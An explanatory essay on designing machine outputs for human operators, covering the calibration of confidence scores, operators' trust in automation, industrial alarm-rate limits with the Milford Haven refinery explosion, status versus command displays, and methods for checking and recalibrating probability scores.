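# Designing Machine Outputs for Human Operators: Information Overload, Update Frequency and Trust in Probabilities

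## What a machine's confidence tells an operator

Many machines now give people estimates. Hospital software estimates a patient's risk of a complication, a weather model estimates the chance of rain, and image software on a drone estimates whether a vehicle belongs to an enemy. An operator is someone who watches a machine's outputs during work and must decide whether to act on them. Many of these outputs come with a confidence score, a number that expresses how likely the output is to be correct or the predicted event is to happen. Designers need statistics to judge whether the score is sound, and human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, to learn how an operator will interpret it.

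*59 Percent Likely Hostile*, an essay by military pilot Daniel Eichler and data engineer Ronald Thompson on the defence commentary site War on the Rocks, describes a hypothetical reconnaissance soldier in the near future. He launches a pocket-sized drone to look for threats along a trail, and fifteen minutes later his tablet vibrates. The application has found three adult men a kilometre ahead and approaching, and it estimates a 59 percent chance that they are hostile, based on their location, activity and appearance. The screen gives him the options to investigate further, pass the track to a remotely piloted aircraft, or coordinate a strike.

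If the system is calibrated, a score of 59 percent means that about 59 of every 100 groups given that score, across all patrols, are hostile and about 41 are not. Eichler and Thompson expect some soldiers to round the number down to a coin toss and conclude that the application has no useful information. They expect others to see a figure well over half and treat the group as enemies. A soldier who does this with every such group will be wrong about 41 times in 100. Eichler and Thompson explain the score in nearly this way, but they write that the group will be "deemed" hostile 59 times in 100, which describes how often the software labels groups hostile, rather than how often they are. They also leave out the condition that the system be calibrated, without which the actual share of hostile groups may not be close to 59 percent.

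Operators may read a probability a little above half as a coin toss, or an admission of ignorance, because of how people use the phrase "fifty-fifty". Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, discuss surveys in which people answer 50 percent suspiciously often. They trace the surplus to the many people who use "fifty-fifty" to mean that they do not know. Their subject is the numbers people produce, so it is only a guess that someone reading 59 percent interprets it the same way.

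A reader can know that 59 percent means 59 cases in 100 and still misunderstand which cases are being counted. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in five cities what the forecast in the title meant. To meteorologists, it means that in 3 out of 10 cases with weather like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day. A majority gave this meaning only in New York. In the four European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30 percent of the time, and the second most common was that it would rain over 30 percent of the area. Gigerenzer and colleagues advise forecasters to state the reference class, which is the class of events the probability refers to. The soldier's 59 percent refers to groups that this application scores at 59 percent, not to all groups on this trail or to a share of the three men.

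### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The statistician Philip Dawid set out the standard definition in 1982. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, over a long run of forecasts, it rains on a share *p* of the days when the forecaster gave a probability of rain close to *p*, for every value of *p*. In symbols, P(event | score = *p*) = *p*, where the score is the stated probability.

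A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* describes one who gives the long-run frequency of rain as his forecast every day. Suppose it rains on 300 days in 1,000, so that the base rate, the frequency of the event among all cases, is 30 percent. He forecasts 30 percent every morning, and it rains on 30 percent of those days. He is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Suppose a second forecaster announces 90 percent on 250 of the days and 10 percent on the other 750, and it rains on 225 of the first group and 75 of the second. She is just as well calibrated, but her forecasts also separate most of the wet days from the dry ones, and this ability to tell cases apart is called discrimination.

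A system can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Meteorologists call calibration "reliability" and use "resolution" for a property closely related to discrimination. Toth, Talagrand and Zhu (2005), in *The Attributes of Forecast Systems*, imagine a system that predicts heavy snow before every rainy day and light snow before every dry one. It separates the two kinds of day without error, but anyone who takes its forecasts literally will expect the wrong weather. Developers can correct this fault by relabelling the outputs if they have a long enough record of forecasts and outcomes. Relabelling can't help a forecaster who always announces 30 percent, because his forecasts contain nothing that distinguishes one day from another. An operator takes the number at face value, so poor calibration can do harm even when discrimination is excellent. On this point, Toth and colleagues side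 with users who put reliability first.

Published results often do not show an operator whether a model's probabilities are accurate. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026), a review of AI models that predict lung complications around surgery, found that most studies gave a measure of discrimination as their main result. A model with high discrimination tends to rank patients who develop complications above those who do not, but this does not establish that 59 in 100 patients with a score of 59 percent will develop them.

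Good calibration over all cases can also hide bad calibration in the cases at hand. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who treats each day as independent of the last. Suppose again that it rains on 30 percent of days, but on 60 percent of the days that follow a wet one. A constant forecast of 30 percent is well calibrated overall, but it is half the true probability on any day after rain. The drone application could likewise be well calibrated across a whole theatre of operations but poorly calibrated in the valley where the operator is working.

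A forecaster's own assurance also cannot establish that its probabilities are well calibrated. Dawid proved that anyone who makes forecasts in sequence, and whose probabilities obey the laws of probability theory, must expect to be well calibrated, however bad the record so far. He found this result awkward for the theory of rational belief. A designer can tell whether a system is calibrated only by comparing its scores with outcomes.

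### What one outcome can show

If the three men turn out to be shepherds, that does not show that the application was wrong. Of every 100 groups that a calibrated system scores at 59 percent, about 41 will be harmless, and this may be one of them. Nor would the men opening fire have proved the score right. As Toth and colleagues stress, calibration and resolution are properties of a forecast system, not of a single forecast. A small number of cases is also weak evidence about the system. Of ten groups scored at 59 percent, anywhere from three to nine could easily be hostile even if the system is working properly.

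Elections are a public example of this, since each one happens only once. Before the 2016 American presidential election, some models gave Hillary Clinton about a 70 percent chance of winning, and many readers took the remaining 30 percent to mean that Donald Trump could not win. When he won, they blamed the polls. Eichler and Thompson observe that a patient with a 30 percent chance of surviving cancer might well think those odds worth fighting for.

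The complaint took another form after the 2024 US presidential election, for which the leading forecasts stood near 50-50. The academics Ben Recht and Leif Weatherby wrote that the forecasters had given up, and that they had promised a razor-thin result but Trump carried every swing state. A statistician replied in the blog post *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) that such a forecast is an estimate like any other, and that nobody accuses the weather service of giving up when it announces a 50 percent chance of rain. The forecast also gave the probability of who would win, not the margin. Polls usually miss by a few points, and forecasters had warned before the vote that an ordinary miss in either direction could give one candidate all seven swing states. The reply is right on the narrow question of what a 50 percent forecast means.

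A single outcome provides some evidence about a system's scores, and how much depends on the scores it is compared with. If one system had scored the three men at 59 percent and a rival had scored them at 1 percent, an attack would favour the first by 59 to 1. If the rival had said 50 percent, the same attack would barely favour the first. A single case can refute a score outright only if the score was 0 or 100 percent.

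### Chance and ignorance

A score of 59 percent can arise because the world is unpredictable or because the model has too little information. Statisticians call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. *Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* illustrates the difference with two women. One, wondering about the next draw in a bingo game, thinks about how the draw might fall on different occasions. The other, wondering about a crime, weighs her evidence and what she may be missing.

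Operators need to respond differently to the two kinds of doubt. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) describes a military image classifier trained to distinguish types of enemy vehicle. If a picture resembles the training data but lacks the features needed to choose between two types, the doubt is aleatoric, and the model's past record is a fair guide to how reliable its score is. If the enemy has painted a vehicle in a camouflage pattern absent from the training data, the doubt is epistemic, and the record is of little help in judging the score because it comes from familiar patterns. An analyst who saw that the model was on unfamiliar ground would know to set its classification aside, but she may not be able to tell this from a single confidence score.

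Tomsett and colleagues report that people tend to use "sure" and "confident" when talking about their own knowledge, and "chance" or "probability" when talking about the world. The name "confidence score" may therefore lead an operator to read a statement about frequencies as one about how well the machine understands the case.

Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on the model. A coin toss is the standard example of chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict its fall better than chance, which would make the uncertainty a lack of knowledge. More generally, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that noise in one model may be structure that a richer model can resolve. The drone application uses location, activity and appearance,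 and some of its uncertainty may be irreducible given only those inputs. A soldier can still reduce that uncertainty by knowing how local fighters dress or by taking a closer look.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the claim, often made in textbooks, that epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data will remove. It argues that some ignorance remains no matter how much data comes from the setting where the system already works, but that a single observation from somewhere else can remove it. For example, thousands more aerial photographs may never show what men in this district carry under their coats, while one search at a checkpoint could. An operator who hears that the system is "still learning" should ask where its new data will come from.

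### Trust that matches the machine

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust when it falls short of them.

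The usual terms for operators' over-reliance and under-reliance on machines, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse means following the machine when its evidence does not warrant it, and disuse means neglecting or rejecting the machine when its evidence warrants following it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that excessive reliance on automated systems has caused harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. Disuse has occurred in paper mills, where some operators refused to use automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

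The word "calibrated" now has two uses that are easy to confuse. A score is calibrated when it matches observed frequencies, while a person's trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's abilities. An operator's trust can be calibrated even when the machine's scores are not, provided the operator knows how far off they are. Dawid remarks that if it rains on only 20 percent of the days when a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, a listener who knows this might do best to assume 20 percent.

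Calibrated trust also has to change as the machine's abilities change. Lee and See use "specificity" for trust that attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. Tomsett and colleagues apply this to single decisions. When every case is high-stakes and the system is unfamiliar, they argue, people must adjust their trust case by case, without months of experience to draw on. The soldier might reasonably rely on the drone to detect people but doubt its judgement of their intentions.

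Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". In the studies they review, more realistic images led people to rely more on automated target cues, and pilots became more likely to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. Such presentation raises trust in bad outputs as well as good ones. It wins back sceptics like those at the paper mill, but it also produces more crews who trust a system too much, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did. Excessive distrust is also a problem, because people stop using a system they distrust and then have no chance to see it perform well.

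Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, accept calibrated trust as a goal for well-defined decisions, where someone can eventually establish whether the machine was right. But they object to extending it to problems whose goals and options are unclear. Their example is a hiker who takes the path that an AI tool correctly recommends as the shorter one, finds no shelter on it when a storm breaks, and is hurt. Her trust in the tool was well placed, but the question of which path was shorter was too narrow. The same objection applies to the soldier. Calibrated trust can help him decide how much weight to put on 59 percent. Whether that is enough for a closer look, or anywhere near enough for a strike, depends on how serious each mistake would be and on options the screen may not list.

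### The price of another output

Each extra output may inform the operator, but it also takes attention. A note of the reference class would guard against one misreading, and a warning of unfamiliar conditions would show whether the machine's uncertainty comes from ignorance or chance. But the soldier would have to read both while moving with his platoon and watching other things, and if both parties walk at five kilometres an hour, they will meet in six minutes.

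Experiments on monitoring support this. In studies that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to watch an automated system caught almost all of its failures. They missed more when they also had other tasks and the automation was highly reliable, and researchers found the same result with experienced pilots and rarer faults. Lee and See also conclude that the amount of supporting information must fit the time available for the decision. On the trail, a second line of text would make 59 percent clearer, but reading it would keep the soldier's eyes on the tablet while the men come closer.

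## Deciding what the operator needs to see

Every output takes attention, so the designer's first task is to decide which ones the operator should receive. Designers do better to start from the decisions the operator has to make and work back to the outputs. Starting from what the model produces and finding room for it on the screen is easier, but it leaves the operator to sort out what matters.

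A designer can start by listing the decisions the operator makes during the work and how long the situation allows for each. The designer can then list every output the machine could produce, along with which of those decisions it could change and who else receives it. If an output could not change anything this operator does, the designer can remove it from the screen or move it somewhere less prominent.

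An output passes this test if it could plausibly take a value that would change what the operator does. Suppose the soldier with the drone would take a closer look at any group that scores between 20 and 90 percent. The score passes because he would walk on if it were 5 percent. A revision from 59 to 63 percent fails because he would take a closer look either way, so the tablet need not vibrate again.

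Listing the other recipients reveals a different problem. If the application sends the same track to the soldier and to an aircraft crew, each may leave it to the other, or both may act on it. The designer should decide who has to respond and let the others see that someone has. A list for the patrol might look like this:

| Output | Action it could change | Time allowed | Who else receives it | What to do with it |
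|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people ahead, approaching | Halt, take cover or go on | Under six minutes | Platoon leader | Interrupt the soldier |
| Score of 59 percent | Look closer or pass on the track | A few minutes | Aircraft crew | Show it with the detection |
| Drone battery at 40 percent | None yet | Until the drone must return | Nobody | Keep it on a second screen, and interrupt when the drone must turn back |
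| Vehicles on a distant road | None on this patrol | Hours | Intelligence staff | Send it only to them |
| Image processing time | None | No limit | Maintenance staff | Log it |

The test can be too strict if the designer applies it to one reading at a time. A pressure gauge that reads normal all morning doesn't change what the operator does, but an operator who has been watching it may notice sooner when it starts to drift. Stanton and colleagues warn in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that cutting alarms can deprive operators of information. It is therefore usually better to make an output less prominent than to delete it, so the operator can still look it up.

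### How control rooms decide what is an alarm

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have had to do this sorting for decades. In early control rooms each alarm needed its own light, wiring and place on the panel, so engineers often had to remove an old alarm to add a new one. Computerised control removed that limit in the 1980s. Engineers could create an alarm by typing in a location and a value, and some installers habitually set alarms at 20 and 80 percent of every instrument's range.

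Three documents now guide the industry. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, published its guide EEMUA 191 in 1999. The International Society of Automation (ISA) followed in 2009 with a standard, ISA-18.2, on which the international standard IEC 62682 is based. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a sound or visible signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", and ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) repeats this definition. A message that a pump has started as planned is therefore not an alarm, even if it is useful. The current edition of EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (2024), has separate sections on alerts, events and prompts, which designers can use to classify messages that don't meet the definition.

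Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and should sound early enough for the operator to carry it out before the situation escalates.

Engineers apply these rules through rationalisation, a review in which a team justifies each alarm in writing. The team records the value that triggers the alarm, the consequence if nobody acts, the action the operator should take, and the alarm's priority and class. For example, a tank's level might rise by one percentage point a minute when an outlet fails. If the operator needs ten minutes to notice the alarm, check it and get someone to close the inlet, the alarm must sound at 90 percent or below to prevent an overflow. The team might choose 85 percent to leave a margin. If a second alarm is triggered by the same level on another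 instrument and requires the same action, the team will probably remove it. If nobody can name an action for an alarm, the team no longer classes it as an alarm.

The team usually sets each alarm's priority by how bad the consequence would be and how little time there is to prevent it. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, gives a target of about 80 percent low, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high priority among the alarms that operators receive. A larger share of high-priority alarms means that either the plant is very unsafe or the priorities are wrong.

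Rationalisation works best alongside regular repair of the alarms that sound most often. *Alarm handling*, by the industry group HPOG, describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85 percent of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. At one site described in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005), rationalisation cut the average alarm rate by about a third, even though it left the system with nearly 20 percent more alarms. Monthly work on the most frequent alarms then brought the rate down to about 6 percent of its original level by the third year. Another site still had high alarm rates after ten years of rationalising, but cut its average by about 75 percent in six months once it began tracking and fixing its worst alarms. Companies volunteered these success stories, so the results show what is possible rather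 than what a typical plant should expect.

### The rate limits and their evidence

Even when every alarm is justified, there may be too many for one person to handle. The IChemE Safety Centre compiled the limits from the three documents as they stood in 2021. These limits apply to one operator's console in a large plant with a central control room, and the centre advises other industries to adjust them.

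| Measure | Target | Sub-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes, steady running | About 1 | About 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | Up to 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1 percent | Up to 2.5 percent |
| Alarms active for a day or more | Fewer than 5 | Up to 20 |

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. The centre defines a flood as starting when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ending when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

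Fairly good evidence supports the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes, though most of it came after EEMUA published the figure. Reising and two colleagues studied video of operators handling upsets in a realistic simulator, and in 2004 they estimated that an alarm takes about 49 seconds to deal with. Other researchers advised against filling more than 80 percent of a person's available time. At that limit, an operator can handle about one alarm a minute.

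Experiments at Louisiana State University tested more directly how many alarms an operator can handle. In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room operators* (Uhack, 2010), 39 student volunteers ran a simulated pipeline at five alarm rates. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, by David Strobhar and Craig Harvey in Chemical Processing, describes this study and a follow-up. In the first study, the students responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, but more slowly at 20. They did better at 20 when the display grouped alarms by priority instead of listing them by time. Harvey, Uhack and Bégat (2015) recommended a maximum of one alarm a minute based on such results.

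The follow-up tested working refinery and pipeline operators, who received 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes for an hour. They took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, when alarms began to queue. Strobhar and Harvey conclude that the published limits are conservative, but they also point out that a limit means little unless it states what other work the operator has. The operators in their study had little to do except answer alarms.

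The steady limit of one alarm in ten minutes has weaker support, since the students did no worse at ten times that rate. The IChemE Safety Centre justifies it by estimating that an operator needs ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. But part of that time is spent waiting, and the operator can often do something else meanwhile. The limit makes more sense as a way to leave operators time for the rest of their job. Designers outside the process industries should find out how long their own outputs take to handle rather than copy the figure.

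### The attention budget

Designers can check whether an operator can manage a set of outputs by multiplying the number per hour by the minutes each one takes, then comparing the result with the minutes the operator has each hour.

Suppose an operator should be busy for no more than 80 percent of the time, or 48 minutes in each hour. If radio calls, records and routine adjustments take 30 of those minutes, 18 are left for alarms. If each alarm takes 49 seconds, the operator can handle 22 an hour. Handling 40 would take almost 33 minutes, so an operator who receives that many must skip nearly half of them, rush, or neglect the other work.

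The time an operator spends on each output varies so much that designers have to measure it. Estimates for plant alarms alone run from 19 to 49 seconds. If a machine's written answer takes three minutes to read and check, six answers an hour take up 18 minutes. Time spent dismissing false alarms also counts.

When outputs take more time than the operator has, the designer can send fewer of them, make each one quicker to handle, or give the operator less other work. Stanton and colleagues found that people were worse at detecting alarms when messages came faster, but the share of relevant messages made no difference. This suggests that raising that share will not help much if the operator still gets the same number of messages per minute. It also matters whether operators come to expect most alerts to be false, a large problem in hospitals that the section on interruptions covers.

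### When the outputs arrive together

An hourly budget is reliable only if outputs arrive fairly evenly, but a single fault in a connected system can set off dozens of alarms. Twelve alarms in an hour average two every ten minutes and, at 49 seconds each, need just under ten minutes of work. If a failed pump sets off all 12 at once, an operator who takes them in order will start on the last one about nine minutes later. If that alarm needed a response within five minutes, the operator will have missed the deadline even though the hourly average is low.

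Reising and Montgomery found this gap between averages and peaks in data from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants. The median console had 1.77 alarms per ten minutes, which EEMUA would class as manageable. Yet 24 of the 37 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms, a level at which EEMUA expects operators to stop using the alarm system. No console stayed within the limit of ten alarms throughout the study. Two came close, but they may have had no serious upset in that time. Companies had tended to submit data from their better consoles, so the industry overall was probably doing worse.

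An explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, shows what such a flood can hide. On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the refinery, and lightning started a fire in the unit that distils crude oil. Staff shut down most of the plant but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The operators then spent about five hours trying to steady it during what HSE calls a barrage of alarms.

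HSE's investigation, *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* (1997), traced the accident to a vessel called the debutaniser. A valve on its outlet was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in until the vessel filled and its contents escaped into the flare system, which burns off excess gas. A drum there was supposed to catch any liquid, but it overfilled too, and the liquid broke a corroded pipe, releasing about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons. The cloud ignited about 110 metres away and exploded at 1.23 pm. The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously, but might have killed many people on a working day.

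In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, about one every 2.3 seconds. Even at 19 seconds each, the fastest average in the later experiments, handling them all would have taken 87 minutes of work, and the operators had about 21 minutes between them. The alarm priorities were little help, because 87 percent of the plant's 2,040 alarms were high priority.

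The operators also had no overview screen of the process. They could call up displays of separate parts of the plant, but none compared the amount of liquid entering the debutaniser with the amount leaving it. That comparison could have revealed the shut valve even while its indicator was wrong. HSE recommended providing overview displays that include these balances and clearly distinguishing safety-critical alarms from the rest. Under the procedure at the start of this section, the balance should have been displayed prominently because seeing it could have changed the decision to keep the unit running.

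A flood like this barely changes a monthly average. A 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute periods, so if a console usually has two alarms in each, an extra 275 alarms will raise the average from 2.00 to 2.06. The share of time in flood can also be misleading, since a target of under 1 percent still allows about seven hours of flooding a month. Designers need to look at the worst ten minutes and what the operator had to do during them.

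One remedy for alarm floods is to make alarms depend on the state of the plant. When a compressor stops, for example, the system can hold back alarms for low flow downstream, because low flow is expected. Ron Besuijen, Beth Blickensderfer and colleagues describe a test of this in Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?*. Eleven working operators at a Canadian ethylene plant each dealt with four simulated compressor failures. In every failure, a valve stayed open although the display showed it as closed, roughly the reverse of the fault at Milford Haven. Ordinary alarms produced about 250 signals per failure, and state-based alarms produced about five.

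The operators reported a much lower workload with five alarms, but the plant burned off about the same amount of gas before they found the faulty valve. The amount fell only when software also took over most of the routine steps, which cut the operator's actions from about 120 to eight. The result comes from a small group at one plant, but it suggests that removing alarms reduces operators' workload during an upset without necessarily helping them find a fault that the remaining displays don't show.

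### Showing a condition or recommending an action

Once designers have decided to include an output, they must choose between a status display, which shows a condition, such as ice on an aircraft's tail, and a command display, which recommends an action, such as a change of flap setting. Command displays seem better when attention is limited, because the operator does not have to work out the response.

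Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared status and command displays in a simulator experiment with 27 pilots, published in 2001. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display, and nine flew without an aid as a baseline. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in which ice built up on the aircraft. The researchers varied whether the aid was right, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

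Pilots with a status or command display handled icing better than pilots with no aid when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong. The drop in performance was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable.

A likely reason is that a status display gives the pilot a diagnosis to check. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can call for opposite responses, and a pilot who reads "tail" can compare that with how the aircraft is behaving. A pilot who sees only a flap setting has to guess the diagnosis behind it before questioning it. The experiment had nine pilots in each group and a single kind of task, so it can't show how large the difference would be elsewhere.

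How often the aid is wrong matters too. Suppose a command saves one minute over a status display when it is right and loses nine minutes when it is wrong. It will save time on average only if it is right in more than 90 percent of cases. The designer especially needs to know how accurate the aid is in unfamiliar situations, where bad advice hurt the pilots most and where there is likely to be the least data on the aid's performance.

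Commands are still the right choice for some work. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend, because pilots may have only seconds to react and the two aircraft must not choose the same direction. Most plant alarms leave more time, and several can share a cause. *OperAItor* (2026) tests language-model agents as operators of a simulated chemical plant. Its 22 alarms follow the usual practice of informing the person or agent in charge without dictating a response, because the right response depends on the underlying condition and not on each alarm separately. A designer can also combine the two approaches by showing the condition first and making the written response from the rationalisation available in one further step.

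The drone application mostly follows this pattern, since it describes the group and offers the soldier several options. But "hostile" is a judgement he can't check from the trail. He can compare a description such as "three adult men, a kilometre ahead, approaching" with what he sees through binoculars, and it is enough for his first decision, whether to stop.

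## Checking that the confidence figure is sound

Before anyone uses the system, the designer can check whether groups scored at 59 percent are hostile 59 times in 100, which the soldier on the trail can't do. To check, the designer runs the system on cases with known outcomes and compares its scores with what happened. The developers must not have used these cases to build the model, because models usually do better on data they were trained on.

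The designer groups the outputs by score and counts how many in each group were right. Suppose a system that only gives scores of 60, 80 or 95 percent produces 1,000 outputs in a test:

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 300 | 174 | 58 percent | 2 points |
| 80 percent | 200 | 130 | 65 percent | 15 points |
| 95 percent | 500 | 440 | 88 percent | 7 points |

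The system is overconfident at every score, and most of all at 80 percent, where it is overconfident by 15 points.

Some of that gap could be luck. The standard error of a share, or how much it varies from sample to sample, is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), where *q* is the share right and *n* is the number of outputs. For 130 right out of 200, it is 3.4 points. The true share probably lies within two standard errors of 65 percent, or between about 58 and 72 percent, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If the test had included only 20 such outputs and 13 had been right, the range would run from about 44 to 86 percent, and the designer couldn't tell whether the score was sound. To measure a share near 65 percent to within 5 points either way, the designer needs about 360 outputs at that score alone. The designer needs more if the outputs are related, since 50 alerts about one patient are weaker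 evidence than 50 alerts about different patients.

A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated system lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. All three points in the example fall below the diagonal.

Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average size of the gap, weighted by each group's share of the outputs. Here it is 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.5 × 7, or 7.1 points.

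The Brier score is calculated from individual outputs instead of groups. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. An output marked 80 percent scores 0.04 when it is right and 0.64 when it is wrong, so the 200 outputs in the example average 0.25. A system that marked every output 50 percent would also score 0.25.

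ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, prefer the Brier score because expected calibration error depends on how the tester groups the scores. Suppose one group contains 100 outputs marked 82 percent, of which 92 are right, and 100 marked 98 percent, of which 88 are right. The average confidence and the share right are both 90 percent, so the measured error is zero, although every score in the group is 10 points off.

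But the Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. The two rain forecasters described earlier are both perfectly calibrated, yet the one who always says 30 percent scores 0.21 and the one who says 90 or 10 percent scores 0.09. The Brier score is therefore useful for choosing between systems, while the table or diagram shows whether an operator can take the numbers literally.

Designers should check most carefully the confidence scores that operators will act on. In a test of logical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the language model GPT-5.2 had an average calibration error of 12 points, but an error of less than 1 point at its highest confidence level. Gemini 3.1 had the same average error, but was also 12 points off at its highest level. Operators who acted only on the most confident answers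 would therefore get much more accurate confidence scores from GPT-5.2, even though the two averages are the same.

### Recalibrating the score

If outputs marked 80 percent are right 65 percent of the time, the simplest repair is to show 65 percent instead. Other methods convert old scores to new ones with a fitted curve, which is S-shaped in Platt scaling. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls, so it can correct more kinds of distortion but is more likely to fit random noise in a small sample.

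The designer needs separate data for fitting the correction and for testing it, because a correction will always look good on the cases used to fit it. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict next-day rain from about 145,000 daily Australian weather records, using 80 percent for training, 10 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing. Correcting the network's probabilities with isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error from 8.9 points to 0.8. On a second dataset of about 255,000 loans, the error fell from 6.4 points to 0.6. Accuracy hardly changed in either case, since recalibration does not improve discrimination.

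### When the setting changes

A sound score can become wrong when the base rate changes, even if the model works as before. Suppose 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients develop a complication. The model gives a 60 percent score to 60 of those 200 and to 40 of the other 800. The score is calibrated, because 60 of the 100 patients who receive it develop the complication.

A second hospital has 2,000 patients, of whom only 100 develop the complication. If the model gives the 60 percent score to the same proportions of patients with and without the complication as before, 30 of those 100 patients and 95 of the other 1,900 receive it. Only 30 of these 125 patients, or 24 percent, develop the complication. The designer can correct for this by multiplying the score's old odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old base-rate odds. This lowers the score's odds from 1.5 to about 0.32, which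 is a probability of 24 percent.

This correction works only if the base rate is all that has changed. A new site may also have different equipment or record-keeping, and a new population may show the same condition in different ways. The designer then needs new outcome data from that site. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that a repair can fall short on unfamiliar material. In one of its comparisons, the repair cut a language model's calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those used to train the repair, and from 30.5 to 18.2 points on other kinds. The repaired model was still slightly worse on unfamiliar questions than the unrepaired model had been on familiar ones.

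Designers therefore need to keep logging scores and outcomes after launch and repeat the test at each site. They can't count on operators to notice a change. In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, Marusich, Files and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that people's trust tends to lag behind changes in a system's reliability.

Logged outcomes can also be misleading. If a high score prompts nurses to treat a patient who then avoids the complication, the score will look too high. A new site avoids this problem if it runs the system for a while before showing staff the scores. Some outcomes are never observed, as when a bank rejects a loan applicant and so never learns whether that person would have repaid.

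A change in the mix of cases matters most when calibration differs between types of case. Suppose 160 of 200 outputs marked 80 percent are right, which is perfect calibration, but the system was right on 95 of 100 daytime cases and only 65 of 100 night-time cases. For night staff, the system is 15 percentage points overconfident, and the overall test doesn't show it. The designer should choose the subgroups before looking at the results, starting with those that a single operator might see all day, such as one ward, shift or type of sensor. Small subgroups have large sampling errors, and if the designer checks 20 of them, one will probably look miscalibrated by chance.

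### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A weather model outputs a probability, but a language model outputs text, so developers have to obtain a confidence figure some other way. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, sort the methods into three families: reading the probabilities the model assigns to its words, asking the model how confident it is, and comparing several answers to the same question. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model may be well calibrated by one method and badly calibrated by another.

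A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B. Confidence in longer answers is harder to measure, because the model may divide its probability between answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

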